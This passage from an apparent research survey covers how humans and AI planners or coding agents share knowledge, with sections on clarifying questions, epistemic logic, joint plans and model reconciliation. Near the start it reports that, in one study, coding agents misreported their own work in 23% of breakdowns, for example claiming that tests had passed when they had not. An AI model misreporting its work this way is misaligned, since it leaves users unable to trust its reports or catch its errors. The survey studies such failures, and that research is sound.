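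Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for the stops and interruptions. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Many of those interruptions probably concerned gaps that the agent had not recognised, since it was still working when the user stepped in.

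Users also push back after an agent finishes. In the SWE-chat data, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. A question helps only if the agent is missing something that the user could tell it, so this figure doesn't mean that an agent that asks in 3% of turns should ask about fifteen times as often.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of breakdowns between coding agents and developers. They used a language model to find 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, counting only those that the developer had complained about or corrected. About a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. In 36% of breakdowns, the largest group, the agent had clearly received an instruction but failed to follow it. A clarifying question would have done little to prevent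 these. Unclear instructions contributed to 15% of breakdowns, acting before learning enough about the project to 11%, and losing track of earlier information to 4%. A breakdown could have several causes, so these three together account for at most 31%.

One developer asked for "pagination," meaning buttons for moving between pages, and the agent instead built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. A quick question would have prevented the mistake, but the agent had no obvious reason to ask because its interpretation was reasonable.

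In 23% of the breakdowns, the agent misreported its own work, such as by saying that a test or an upload had succeeded when it had not. Such reports mislead the human about what the planner knows. Someone who reads that the tests passed will assume the agent has checked its work, and will be less likely to mention a problem the tests should have caught.

Users look at plans more critically than at single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plan review is evidently not always a formality. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, and the other 61% may include plans with false assumptions that nobody noticed. Approval habits are also changing, because in August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

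### Working out causes

In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. The logs fit three explanations for the difference in interruptions. Experienced users may have learned to recognise when the agent is missing something, or they may take on harder tasks. They may also need to interrupt more because they approve fewer steps, while someone who approves every step can stop a mistake before it starts.

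The pilot survey raises a similar problem. Of the pilots who had never flown a computerised cockpit, 72% reported surprises and 54% reported modes or features they did not understand. Among those who had, the figures were 42% and 11%. Experience is the obvious explanation, but the more experienced group had only 19 pilots, and because pilots were not assigned to cockpits at random, the groups may have differed in other ways.

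A person's message can improve an agent's work without supplying information the agent lacked. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines 162 messages that a person sent to coding agents while trying to make low-level software run faster. Every large gain followed a question that either made the agent look at a different part of the system or rejected its claim to have reached a limit, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. This was a single project, and the agents could measure the software's speed themselves, so they could find most of the facts on their own. An agent that doesn't know which payment card to delete can't find out by investigating further. Still, counting every useful message as evidence of private information overestimates how often the person has it.

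Logs also don't record what people think, and when a developer quietly fixes the agent's mistake, there is no complaint to count. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the breakdowns from the conversation. In a random sample of 100 breakdowns that they checked by hand, the language model's label for the cause, which could be "unclear", matched the experts' agreed label 72% of the time. Two experts working separately had agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

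Interviews and questionnaires reveal only the beliefs that operators are aware of. Pilots could describe times when the flight computer did something unexpected, but not false beliefs that no flight had yet exposed, so a pilot with many such beliefs might truthfully report no surprises. Sarter and Woods learned more from discussions between crews and instructors during training, when pilots who could operate the system had to explain why it worked. Some pilots turned out to be following memorised recipes.

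The hotline fault comes closest to an experiment. The software caused the error, not the workers, so researchers could compare what people did with what the tool should have shown. Such faults are rare, and nobody can arrange one on a real hotline.

Sarter and Woods did something similar in a simulator, where twenty experienced pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco and faced the problems from the survey. For example, after a pilot had entered a new cruise speed and altitude, the researchers asked whether the pilot expected these to carry over to the descent. Because they knew the answer, they could tell at once whether the pilot understood the computer, without waiting for the aircraft to do something surprising. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the flight revealed misunderstandings that could matter in an unusual situation with little time to respond.

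## Theory of joint planning: why partners must know what each other knows

A team can plan badly even when its members together know every fact they need. Suppose the robot in the lobby of the damaged building has a low battery. Its human partner knows that rubble blocks the short east corridor. The robot knows that it has enough charge for the long west corridor only if it goes there directly. Anyone who knew both facts would send it west. But the human doesn't know about the battery, thinks a wasted trip would lose them only five minutes, and puts off radioing the robot about the rubble. The robot still has the old floor plan, so it drives east to the rubble, turns round, and runs out of charge in the west corridor.

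### The logic of knowledge

Computer scientists describe such situations with a logic of knowledge, which Halpern and Moses applied to networks of computers in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). In this logic, an agent can know only true statements, and its knowledge depends only on what it started with and what it has observed since. The robot's model wrongly lists the east corridor as clear, so the robot has a false belief about the corridor rather than knowledge.

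| Symbol | Meaning | Example in the damaged building |
|---|---|---|
| K_r φ | The robot knows φ. | Its battery is low. |
| D φ | Someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ (distributed knowledge). | The robot must go west at once. |
| E φ | Every member knows φ. | Rubble blocks the east corridor, once the human has told the robot. |
| C φ | Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end (common knowledge). | The layout before the fire, if both have the same floor plan and both know this. |

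Common knowledge of a fact implies that everyone knows it, which in turn implies distributed knowledge. The reverse does not hold unless the members share a single memory, as some parallel computers do. A person and a robot don't, so they have to communicate. In the lobby, "go west at once" is distributed knowledge, but neither partner knows it alone. Either partner could fix this with one message, about the rubble or the battery, but would have to realise that the other needs it.

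Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, apply the same logic to a person operating a machine. The operator, the machine and the environment each have a local state, which for the operator is the information currently available to her. She knows something only if it holds in every situation that fits her local state. While the brake-fluid warning light is off, for example, a driver can't tell a slow leak from sound brakes. Similarly, the robot's screen shows "east corridor" whether or not a sensor has checked it. Moses and Shamo want an operator's knowledge to be true and also sufficient for her to recognise when the system is misbehaving. The robot's screen doesn't give her enough information to do that, even if she has heard about the rubble.

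### How many levels a team needs

To go west, the robot needs to know only about the rubble, not whether the human knows that it knows. Such higher levels of knowledge matter when one member's action depends on what the other will conclude.

Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle. In a group of children, only Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are muddy themselves. Every child already knew what he announced, but Alice had thought that Bob might be the only muddy child, in which case he would have seen no mud. After the announcement, she expects Bob to answer "yes" the first time if he is the only one. When he answers "no", she works out that he must see mud on her, and both children answer "yes" the second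 time. If the father had told each child privately, the information would not have helped them.

In some tasks, no finite number of levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge is enough. Two generals on separate hills can win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. If the first general proposes attacking at dawn, he can't be sure his message arrived. The second can send a confirmation, but then she can't be sure it arrived, and so on. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, the generals can attack only when the attack is common knowledge, and unreliable messages can't make it common knowledge. Any procedure that rules out a lone attack therefore ensures that neither general ever attacks.

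Real teams accept some risk instead. Halpern and Moses also define weaker states of knowledge that are enough when actions need only happen within a set time of each other. In the rubble example, one reply is usually enough if it repeats the content of the message. If the robot replies "east corridor blocked", the sender can tell that its software did not transcribe "east" as "west", which "message received" would not show.

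### What a shared plan requires

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, try to set out what team members must believe and intend to have a joint plan, which they call a SharedPlan. The members must mutually believe in a recipe, which is the set of actions that make up the task and the constraints on them. Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but it can be false. The members must intend the whole task to succeed, and each must intend the others to succeed at their parts. Whoever does a part must have a plan for it.

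In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the starter, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Dan doesn't need to know Kate's recipe for the starter, but they must mutually believe that she has one and can carry it out. In the formal definition, Kate plans to use a particular recipe, while Dan need only believe that some recipe exists.

This reduces talking, but it can also hide conflicts. If Kate doesn't know that the lasagne needs mushrooms, she may use them all in her starter, even though she wants Dan to succeed. Grosz and Kraus write that to be sure of catching every such conflict, the cooks would have to work out all the ways the other might proceed or keep each other fully informed all the time. They consider both impractical, and expect designers to build in more shared detail where an unforeseen conflict would do serious damage.

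The human in the damaged building is in Dan's position. She believes that the robot has some way to reach the stairwell and can carry it out, and the planning model supports the same conclusion. The team can have all the beliefs and intentions of a SharedPlan even if the robot's route runs through a blocked corridor. The problem is her belief in the robot's ability, which she can't check without seeing the facts behind the route. In Grosz and Kraus's model, her intention that the robot succeed leads her to help it, but only if she notices that it needs help.

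### Joint commitment and silence

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with the example of a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this, but that is not enough to keep the convoy together. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can give up and speed away without telling B. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on alone. B might foresee this and be afraid to stop.

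Their solution is a joint commitment. The drivers keep their goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible or already achieved gives it up, but takes on a new goal of making this mutually believed. Each driver can therefore keep going without constantly checking on the other, because he can expect to hear if his effort becomes pointless. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts this with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate without being a team.

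The duty to speak depends on what the team has committed to. Rubble in the east corridor doesn't make it impossible to reach the stairwell, so a commitment to that goal alone wouldn't oblige the human to mention it. A commitment to a plan that uses the east corridor would, because the rubble makes that plan impossible. Taken literally, the duty is then stricter than the earlier rule that a call is worthwhile only when its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. Because the human heard about the rubble privately, the robot can't know that she knows about it. So even if she is certain that the robot knows too, the belief isn't mutual and she should call anyway. A team that followed the duty literally would avoid the wasted trip, but it would also spend a lot of time on calls that tell the other side nothing new.

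A joint commitment also makes silence informative. As long as A gets no signal, he can assume that B still needs him. A person may likewise take a robot's silence as a sign that its plan still works. But a planner that doesn't recognise a gap in its knowledge has found no problem to report, so it stays silent whether it has found the corridor clear or never checked it.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, argue that partners agree, usually without saying so, to repair any faulty knowledge or assumption they detect. In one of their examples, a patient's heart rate had dropped and a resident's treatment had pushed it too high. A senior anaesthetist came back into the operating theatre, glanced at the monitors and remarked that the patient's heart was beating fast. The resident answered that this was better than slow. The remark had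 shown him how his colleague understood the situation, and his brief reply corrected that understanding. A planner can take part in such an exchange only if its designers have given it a way to state its assumptions and accept corrections. Johnson and colleagues hold that, in teamwork generally, one partner can give help or information only if the other can take it.

### The value of seeing what the planner knows

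A simple calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much a team gains from seeing what the planner knows. As in the rule for radio calls, the team loses *c* by telling the planner a fact, and a larger amount *L* if the planner lacks the fact and nobody supplies it. Let *q* be the actual chance that the planner lacks the fact.

A human who can't see what the planner knows has two choices. Telling costs *c*, and silence costs *qL* on average, so the best she can do is the smaller of the two, min(*c*, *qL*). If she can see what the planner knows, she speaks only when the fact is missing, which costs *qc* on average. For each fact, seeing therefore saves

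min(*c*, *qL*) − *qc*

The table applies this to ten facts, with *c* set to one minute and *L* to thirty. Each policy's result is given in average minutes, and the last column compares telling only what is missing with the better of the other two policies.

| Chance that the planner lacks each fact | Tell everything | Tell nothing | Tell only what is missing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
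| 3.3% (1 in 30) | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 150 | 5 | 5 |

Seeing what the planner knows helps most when *q* equals *c*/*L*, here 1 in 30, because telling and staying silent then have the same expected loss and the human has no reason to prefer either. If the planner nearly always has the facts, or nearly always lacks them, a fixed habit of staying silent or telling works almost as well.

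These figures assume that the human knows *q*. If *q* is 10% but she thinks it is 1%, she expects silence to lose the team 3 minutes, so she says nothing, and the team loses 30 on average. Seeing what the planner knows would then save 29 minutes instead of 9. A display therefore helps most when people wrongly think they don't need one, and those people may also be the least likely to look at it.

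Checking a display takes time too. In the 10% row, the saving is 54 seconds per fact, so a display that takes a minute to check for each fact would be worse than telling the planner everything. The calculation also assumes that losses add up, which they often don't. The missing fact about the rubble would have delayed the robot by five minutes if its battery had been full, but the battery was low and the whole mission failed.

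### Planners that track beliefs

So far, the human has had to work out what the planner knows. Some planners instead track what the human believes so they can prevent false beliefs that would spoil the task.

*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) uses the example of a robot and a person cooking pasta. The robot turns on the stove, the person fetches the pasta from the next room, and either of them can salt the water. Someone coming back into the kitchen can see that the stove is on but not whether the water is salted. The planner keeps one record of the facts and another of what the person probably believes. When the robot adds the salt, the planner updates the record of facts, but it updates the record of beliefs only if the person is present.

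The planner can therefore predict that she will return with a false belief and may salt the water again. It can prevent this by having the robot tell her, or wait and add the salt when she is there to see it. The robot also has to clean the counter, which is not part of the shared task. She may also be wrong about whether the counter is clean, but that won't affect the pasta, so the robot doesn't mention it.

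*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a planner that also keeps a record of what the person thinks the robot may have done. In its example, a robot and a person sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, one for each table. The person fetches a cube from the far table and returns to find one cube gone from the main table. She can see where it went if the boxes are transparent, but if they are opaque, she has to consider both boxes possible. The robot can tell her, wait for her to ask, or put its next cube into the correct box while she watches. The last option informs her without speech but delays the robot's own work.

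People can also be wrong about which plans are possible. In Zhang and Williams (2023), *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming*, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person chooses coffee or juice. Coffee must go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may not know this. The robot can let her choose first and fetch the right container, explain the rule, or announce that it wants her to choose coffee. If she has already decided and the robot doesn't know what she chose, it can ask. The planner chooses among these options by simulating several steps ahead. An earlier planner, Pike, could only adapt to a partner's actions, because it treated the set of workable plans as common knowledge.

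### Choosing the least to send

*Helpful Information Sharing for Partially Informed Planning Agents* (Keren, Wies and Bernardini, 2023) studies a helper who knows more than an agent and wants to send it as little information as possible, for instance because the agent is under water, where bandwidth is scarce. The helper looks for the smallest set of facts that guarantees the agent can reach its goal.

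In their example, a robot has to cross a room divided into squares. Its sensor detects an obstacle in a neighbouring square but doesn't show which square. Driving into an obstacle could trap the robot, so it turns back whenever it is unsure and eventually gives up. The helper needs to tell it only that two particular squares are free. The robot can find out about the other free squares for itself or doesn't need them. Selecting only the facts the robot needs goes further than telling the planner everything it lacks, as in the calculation above.

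To find the smallest set of facts to reveal, Keren and colleagues turn the problem into an ordinary planning problem. They replace each fact with two others: that the agent knows it is true, and that the agent knows it is false. They also add actions in which the helper reveals a fact, and give each a larger penalty than all the other actions combined, so the plan with the lowest total penalty contains as few revelations as possible. In seven types of test problem, the helper had to reveal one to about two facts on average. Guaranteeing the best plan, rather than any plan that works, sometimes took more, and in a set of delivery problems the average rose from 1.8 facts to 4.2. Depending on the type, the method solved 45% to 100% of the problems within its time and memory limits.

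### When the helper is wrong about its partner

These methods all start with a description of what the other partner believes. Keren and colleagues give the helper the agent's planning model and assume that the helper knows everything the agent knows. Like Fang and colleagues, they also assume that the true situation is always among those the agent considers possible. Their method therefore doesn't cover an unrecognised gap like the one in the lobby, even if the helper can read the robot's whole map.

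The belief-tracking planners have a similar weakness. Favier and colleagues prove that their planner is sound and complete, but the proof depends on the model of the person they give the planner. If that model treats everyone in the kitchen as watching, the planner will count a person looking at her phone as having seen the salt go in. Shekhar and colleagues let the person be wrong about the facts, but assume that she understands the robot's abilities and tasks. They also treat the robot's beliefs as true, so their planner could correct the person when she is right and the robot is wrong. Zhang and Williams allow the robot to be unsure what the person believes, but someone has to build the possible beliefs into the model in advance.

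The description doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Return to the ten facts in the 10% row, where telling only what is missing took one minute. Suppose that the helper overlooks a share *e* of the missing facts because it thinks the planner already has them. The average cost rises to

(1 − *e*) + 30*e* = 1 + 29*e* minutes

This stays below the ten minutes it takes to tell everything as long as *e* is less than about 31%. If a missing fact wastes 300 minutes instead of 30, the limit falls to about 3%. Choosing what to send makes sense when messages take a lot of time and mistakes do little harm. When mistakes are very harmful, it is safer to repeat things the planner probably knows.

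People probably can't predict a robot's beliefs well enough to stay below such limits. In Thellman and Ziemke's ball experiment, 74% of first predictions were wrong, and about 30% were still wrong after five trials. The comparison is rough, because some of those mistakes would only have led to an unnecessary message. But if a helper overlooked 74% of the facts the robot was missing, choosing what to send would take about 22 minutes, more than twice as long as telling the robot everything. At 30%, it would save almost no time. A helper could do better by checking its model of the planner before relying on it. Model reconciliation updates that model directly, and a planner that recognises it is missing facts can ask for them, though its questions also take up the human's time.

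## Theory of model reconciliation: comparing the planner's model with the human's picture of it

If a person has a wrong picture of a planner's model, the planner can try to correct it by telling her where the two differ. Older planners that explained themselves mostly gave reasons drawn from their own model alone, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call a soliloquy in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Such an explanation may help an expert debug the software, but reasons that are sound in the planner's model can make no sense to someone with a different model in mind. The paper proposes changing the human's model until the plan makes sense in it.

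### The formal setting

Call the planner's model *R* and the human's version of it *H*. C(π, *R*) is the cost of plan π in model *R*, which is the sum of its actions' costs if the plan reaches the goal and infinite if it doesn't. C*(*R*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan needs explaining when

C(π, *R*) = C*(*R*) but C(π, *H*) > C*(*H*)

The planner has no cheaper plan, but the human either sees one or thinks that this plan will fail.

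An explanation is a set of changes to *H*. Each change adds a statement that *R* contains or removes one that it doesn't, so the human's version can only move towards the planner's. The explanation is complete if, in the updated version *H′*, the plan is as cheap as any other:

C(π, *H′*) = C*(*H′*)

Chakraborti and colleagues also accept partial explanations, which narrow the difference in cost without closing it.

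They require an optimal plan because a human who agrees that a long route works may still wonder why the robot didn't take a shorter one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and points out that for hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with discrete steps, no algorithm can always find one. The theory also assumes that the human can find the optimal plan in her version of the model as well as the planner could.

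### A robot that has to tuck in its arm

The main example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and an adjustable torso. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Someone steering it could easily think these steps are unnecessary and skip them.

The robot has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. The human expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down. Her version of the model lacks three statements:

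- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot can tell her any combination of these. If every action costs the same, the eight combinations work out as follows.

| What the robot tells her | Cheapest plan in her updated version | The robot's plan in that version | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 actions | Works, but has an unnecessary step | No |
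| A | 4 actions | Works | Yes |
| B | 4 actions, with a separate crouch | Fails because the torso is still raised | No |
| C | 3 actions | Works, but has an unnecessary step | No |
| A and B | 5 actions, with a tuck and a crouch | Fails because the torso is still raised | No |
| A and C | 4 actions | Works | Yes |
| B and C | 4 actions | Works | Yes |
| A, B and C | 4 actions | Works | Yes |

Statement A is enough to explain the plan. But if she later learns from someone else that B is also true, her model matches the row "A and B", where the plan seems to be missing a necessary crouch. The explanation then no longer works.

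### Four types of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation. A plan patch lists every difference between the planner's model and the human's in the costs, preconditions and effects of the actions in the plan. A model patch lists every difference between the two models. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal in the human's model. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that also keeps the plan optimal no matter which of the remaining differences the human learns later.

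The last column of this table gives the lengths they found in four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models.

| Type | In the Fetch example | Always complete? | Always lasts? | Length with ten differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | A, B and C | No | No | 4 to 8 |
| Model patch | A, B and C | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Minimally complete | A | Yes | No | 2 or 3 |
| Minimally monotonic | B and C, or A and C | Yes | Yes | 3 to 5 |

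A plan patch can be long and still omit the difference that would answer the human's question. Suppose the human in the damaged building wonders why the robot doesn't take the lift. The plan doesn't use the lift, so a plan patch won't tell her that the robot can't use it. A plan patch also leaves out differences in the starting state, such as a blocked corridor.

A minimally complete explanation suits a single task, while a monotonic one suits a longer collaboration in which the human keeps learning about the robot. A monotonic explanation also helps when the planner isn't sure how much the human already knows. If she might have heard B, telling her only A is risky, but telling her both A and C works whether or not she has.

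How much shorter these explanations are depends on the task. In Mars rover problems with ten differences, one or two statements were enough, but in delivery problems with five differences, a complete explanation needed four or all five. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up, tests such explanations on people in a mock search-and-rescue task.

### Searching through possible models

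An ordinary planner searches through possible states of the world. To find a minimally complete explanation, the software searches through possible versions of the human's model:

1. It breaks both models down into single statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", and finds the ones that only one model contains.
2. It puts the human's version, with no changes, in a queue.
3. It takes the version with the fewest changes from the queue and finds the cheapest plan in it.
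4. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, it stops and returns the changes it has made.
5. Otherwise it creates every version that is one change closer to the planner's model, adds the new ones to the queue, and returns to step 3.

The search tries versions with fewer changes first, so the first explanation it finds is the shortest. In the Fetch example, it would reject the unchanged version, try the single statements and stop at A. To save time, it begins with changes to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the human would currently expect.

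The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the planner's model and checks how much the robot can leave out. Leaving out either A or B alone does no harm. Leaving out C produces the row "A and B", where the plan fails, so the search can also discard every other version without C, including the row "A", which works only until the human learns more. Leaving out both A and B produces the row "C", which also fails. The robot can therefore leave out only one statement, either A or B.

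These searches are slow because checking each version of the model requires solving a planning problem, and each extra difference doubles the number of versions, so ten differences give 1,024. In one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. In another, the search took only 48 seconds with ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a test that checks three conditions and is quicker because it doesn't search for an optimal plan. The robot's plan must reach the goal, it must now rate better or the plan the human expected must now fail, and every action must contribute something a later step needs. The test usually found explanations of the same length. In two delivery problems, however, it returned three changes when a complete explanation needed five, so the human could still have seen a better plan.

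The order of the statements can matter too. In *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), Amy wants to go shopping. Monica tells her that the car is ready and the rain will soon stop, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. Zakershahrak and colleagues think people revise the plan they expect after each new fact, so a good order spares them unnecessary revisions. With Fetch, the order A, B, C takes the expected plan from three actions to four, then five, then back to four. If the robot uses the order C, A, B, the expected plan changes only once.

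### Doing what the human expects

A robot can often avoid explaining by choosing an explicable plan, one that works in its own model and is close to what the human expects. Such a plan usually costs more. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner weigh the extra cost against the length of the explanation. It chooses the plan π and explanation *E* with the lowest value of

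|*E*| + α × (C(π, *R*) − C*(*R*))

where |*E*| is the number of changes it has to explain and α sets how much extra cost matters. The plan must also be optimal in the human's version after the explanation.

In their example, a robot is in a collapsed building and its commander has a map from before the collapse. The route she expects the robot to take is blocked. The robot's easiest route goes through a gap that opened in the collapse, and explaining it takes three statements, two about new openings and one about the blocked route. The robot could instead clear the rubble from a corridor on her map, which is more work but only requires telling her that her expected route is blocked. Even the most explicable plan can need some explanation, because the plan she has in mind may be impossible.

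On average across a set of such maps, the lowest-cost plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 statements, intermediate plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. If these averages described a single problem, the fully explicable plan would be the best choice only for α below about 0.13, where one statement counts as much as seven or eight units of extra plan cost. That weight might suit a robot with a very poor radio link, but it is high for one sentence to a commander who is listening. The formula also leaves out the effort of checking a plan, and people in a test of the method still asked for an explanation of about a third of the explicable plans.

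A planner can learn what people expect without having their whole model. In Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, a human with an old floor plan told a robot which room to visit next, and the robot could detect obstacles that the human couldn't see. After each move, the system asked the human whether the move made sense. A planner trained on 34 runs with these answers then produced plans for four new maps. The share of actions that made sense was 0.82 for this planner, 0.67 for an ordinary planner and 0.81 for plans made with a human in control. The difference between the two planners came entirely from two of the four maps. Zakershahrak and Zhang did not test whether the more explicable plans helped the team work better.

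### When the planner is wrong

Both approaches treat the planner's model as correct and any difference from it as the human's mistake. That is reasonable in the collapsed building, where the robot has seen the rubble and the commander hasn't, but not in the lobby, where only the human knows about the rubble.

Suppose the lobby robot somehow has an accurate record of what she thinks its map shows, including a blocked east corridor. The robot's plan to go east is impossible according to that map, so the shortest explanation is "the east corridor is clear". This explanation accurately reports the robot's planning model and is complete by the formal definition, but it is false because the corridor is in fact blocked. If she takes it as a fact about the building, she will replace her true belief with the robot's false one.

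Model reconciliation uses the difference between the two models only to decide what to tell the human. The difference is also evidence that the planner's model may be wrong. If a person expects the robot to list a corridor as blocked, she may well have a reason, and a cautious robot would ask for it.

An explicable plan would do better here, but only by luck. The robot would go west because she expects it to, even though its own model shows a shorter route. But the false entry would remain in the model and could send the robot east on its next trip.

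More likely, the robot would explain nothing. Both partners started with the same floor plan, so the robot would probably assume that her picture of its map still shows the corridor as clear, and it would find no difference to report. A full model patch wouldn't help, because it too contains only the differences the robot can find. Here it would be more useful for the robot to list the facts its plan depends on, whether or not it thinks she agrees with them.

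Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot has no direct access to the human's model and would have to learn it, but they assume the model is available so that they can concentrate on how to compute explanations. A rough estimate of the human's model may often be good enough to make a correct plan understandable, which is their purpose. The unrecognised gap is harder because the robot has to detect a belief the human holds about it when it has no reason to suspect that belief.

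### Letting the human answer back

One reply to this objection is that a stated difference gives the human something to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that she may negotiate after hearing an explanation, for example to get the robot's model updated, and Zakershahrak and colleagues note that an explanation may lead to an "error report". If she has just heard about the rubble, the statement "the east corridor is clear" is much more likely to prompt a correction than a route on a screen. But she has to understand that the statement comes from the robot's model and is not a fresh observation. The robot could make this clear by saying "the floor plan from before the fire shows the east corridor as clear".

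*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of correction in a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records for the reason. It checks whether the records include that type of object, whether the robot can perform the action, whether it has located the object, and whether a precondition is unmet. If the robot answers that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software then overwrites the false entry.

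Besch and colleagues tested the method on a simulated copy of the robot in 40 situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of the missing preconditions. Many of the errors came from the names in the robot's records. A kitchen cabinet, for example, was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag, much as the crew near Cali misread the letter R. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised the share of missing preconditions explained correctly to 92%. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so these figures don't show how well users would spot and correct errors.

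The method depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. People ask why when a false belief stops the robot from acting, but the lobby robot's false belief lets it produce a plan as normal, so nobody has an obvious reason to ask. Corrections can also introduce errors. When a user contradicts the robot about a precondition, the software accepts the correction without checking it, so a user who is wrong about the drawer can put a false fact into a correct model.

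### Dialogue without a known human model

Another reply is that the robot can learn the human's model by talking to her. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, describe a dialogue in which a red block is on top of a blue one and the goal is to have the blue one on top. The robot proposes to lift off the red block, put it down, pick up the blue one and stack it on the red one. The human replies that stacking the blue block on the red one would be enough. The robot works out what her plan is missing and tells her that it must be holding a block to stack it. She suggests picking up the blue block and stacking it. The robot tells her that it can't pick up a block with something on top, and she agrees to its plan.

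The robot never sees its human partner's whole model, only her counter-proposals, which show it where her plan fails. Even when they agree on a plan, their models may differ. Her model still lacks a condition for lifting one block off another, and neither of them will notice until a different task depends on it.

Dung and Son allow the human four replies. She can accept the explanation, point out that part of it is redundant, explain why the plan won't work in her model, or offer a more efficient plan. She can't reject any of the robot's facts as false. In the lobby, she could reply that the plan won't work because the east corridor isn't clear, and the robot would presumably answer that it is. Dung and Son assume that both sides are truthful, but a truthful robot could still be wrong if its map is out of date. In their system, a program plays the human and always accepts the robot's corrections.

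*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives her more opportunity to object. She asks about a decision, the robot gives an argument for it, and either side can refute the other's arguments, so she can bring up the rubble. But the aim is for her to understand the robot's decision, even if she still disagrees with it, so the dialogue would count as a success if she understood exactly why the robot was about to drive into the rubble.

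### Tracing a disagreement to its source

Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, come closer to what the lobby team needs, because their dialogue is a search for the point where the two sides begin to differ. Their BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent chooses from a library of ready-made plans according to its current beliefs. The human and the agent each have a record of what they think happened at every step, and these records may differ.

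The dialogue begins with a question about why the agent did or didn't do something. An action is explained by the plan that contained it, and a plan by the beliefs that triggered it. A belief comes from an observation or from an earlier plan, which the other side can question in turn.

In their example, a robot was supposed to drive to a waypoint and then to a site where it would drill for a sample, but it stopped at the waypoint. The human asks why it didn't move on, and the robot asks why she expected it to. She names the plan and its three conditions: the robot was at the waypoint, it had the goal of moving on, and the terrain was safe. The robot agrees with the first two but answers that the terrain had stopped being safe, which is the exact belief on which they differ. When she asks why, it reports when it observed this.

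Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end, because the questions keep leading back to earlier steps and the record has a beginning. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a plan that only one side has, different priorities among the plans, or different observations.

This dialogue works whichever side is right about the world. If the human in the lobby asks why the robot went east, the dialogue can lead back to the entry "east corridor clear" and the floor plan it came from, so she would see both the error and its source. But the dialogue needs a visible disagreement to start from, and the examples concern actions a robot has already taken or failed to take. To prevent the wasted trip, she would have to start the same dialogue about the proposed plan.

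The dialogue may also find only one disagreement at a time, and it doesn't specify how either side should change its beliefs afterwards. The implementation uses two software agents that apply the rules perfectly and never forget a belief, so the proofs don't guarantee that a person would reach the source of the disagreement.

### Facts that neither side can name

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) say that explanation requires a shared vocabulary. Dung and Son likewise assume that the human and the robot describe the world in the same terms.

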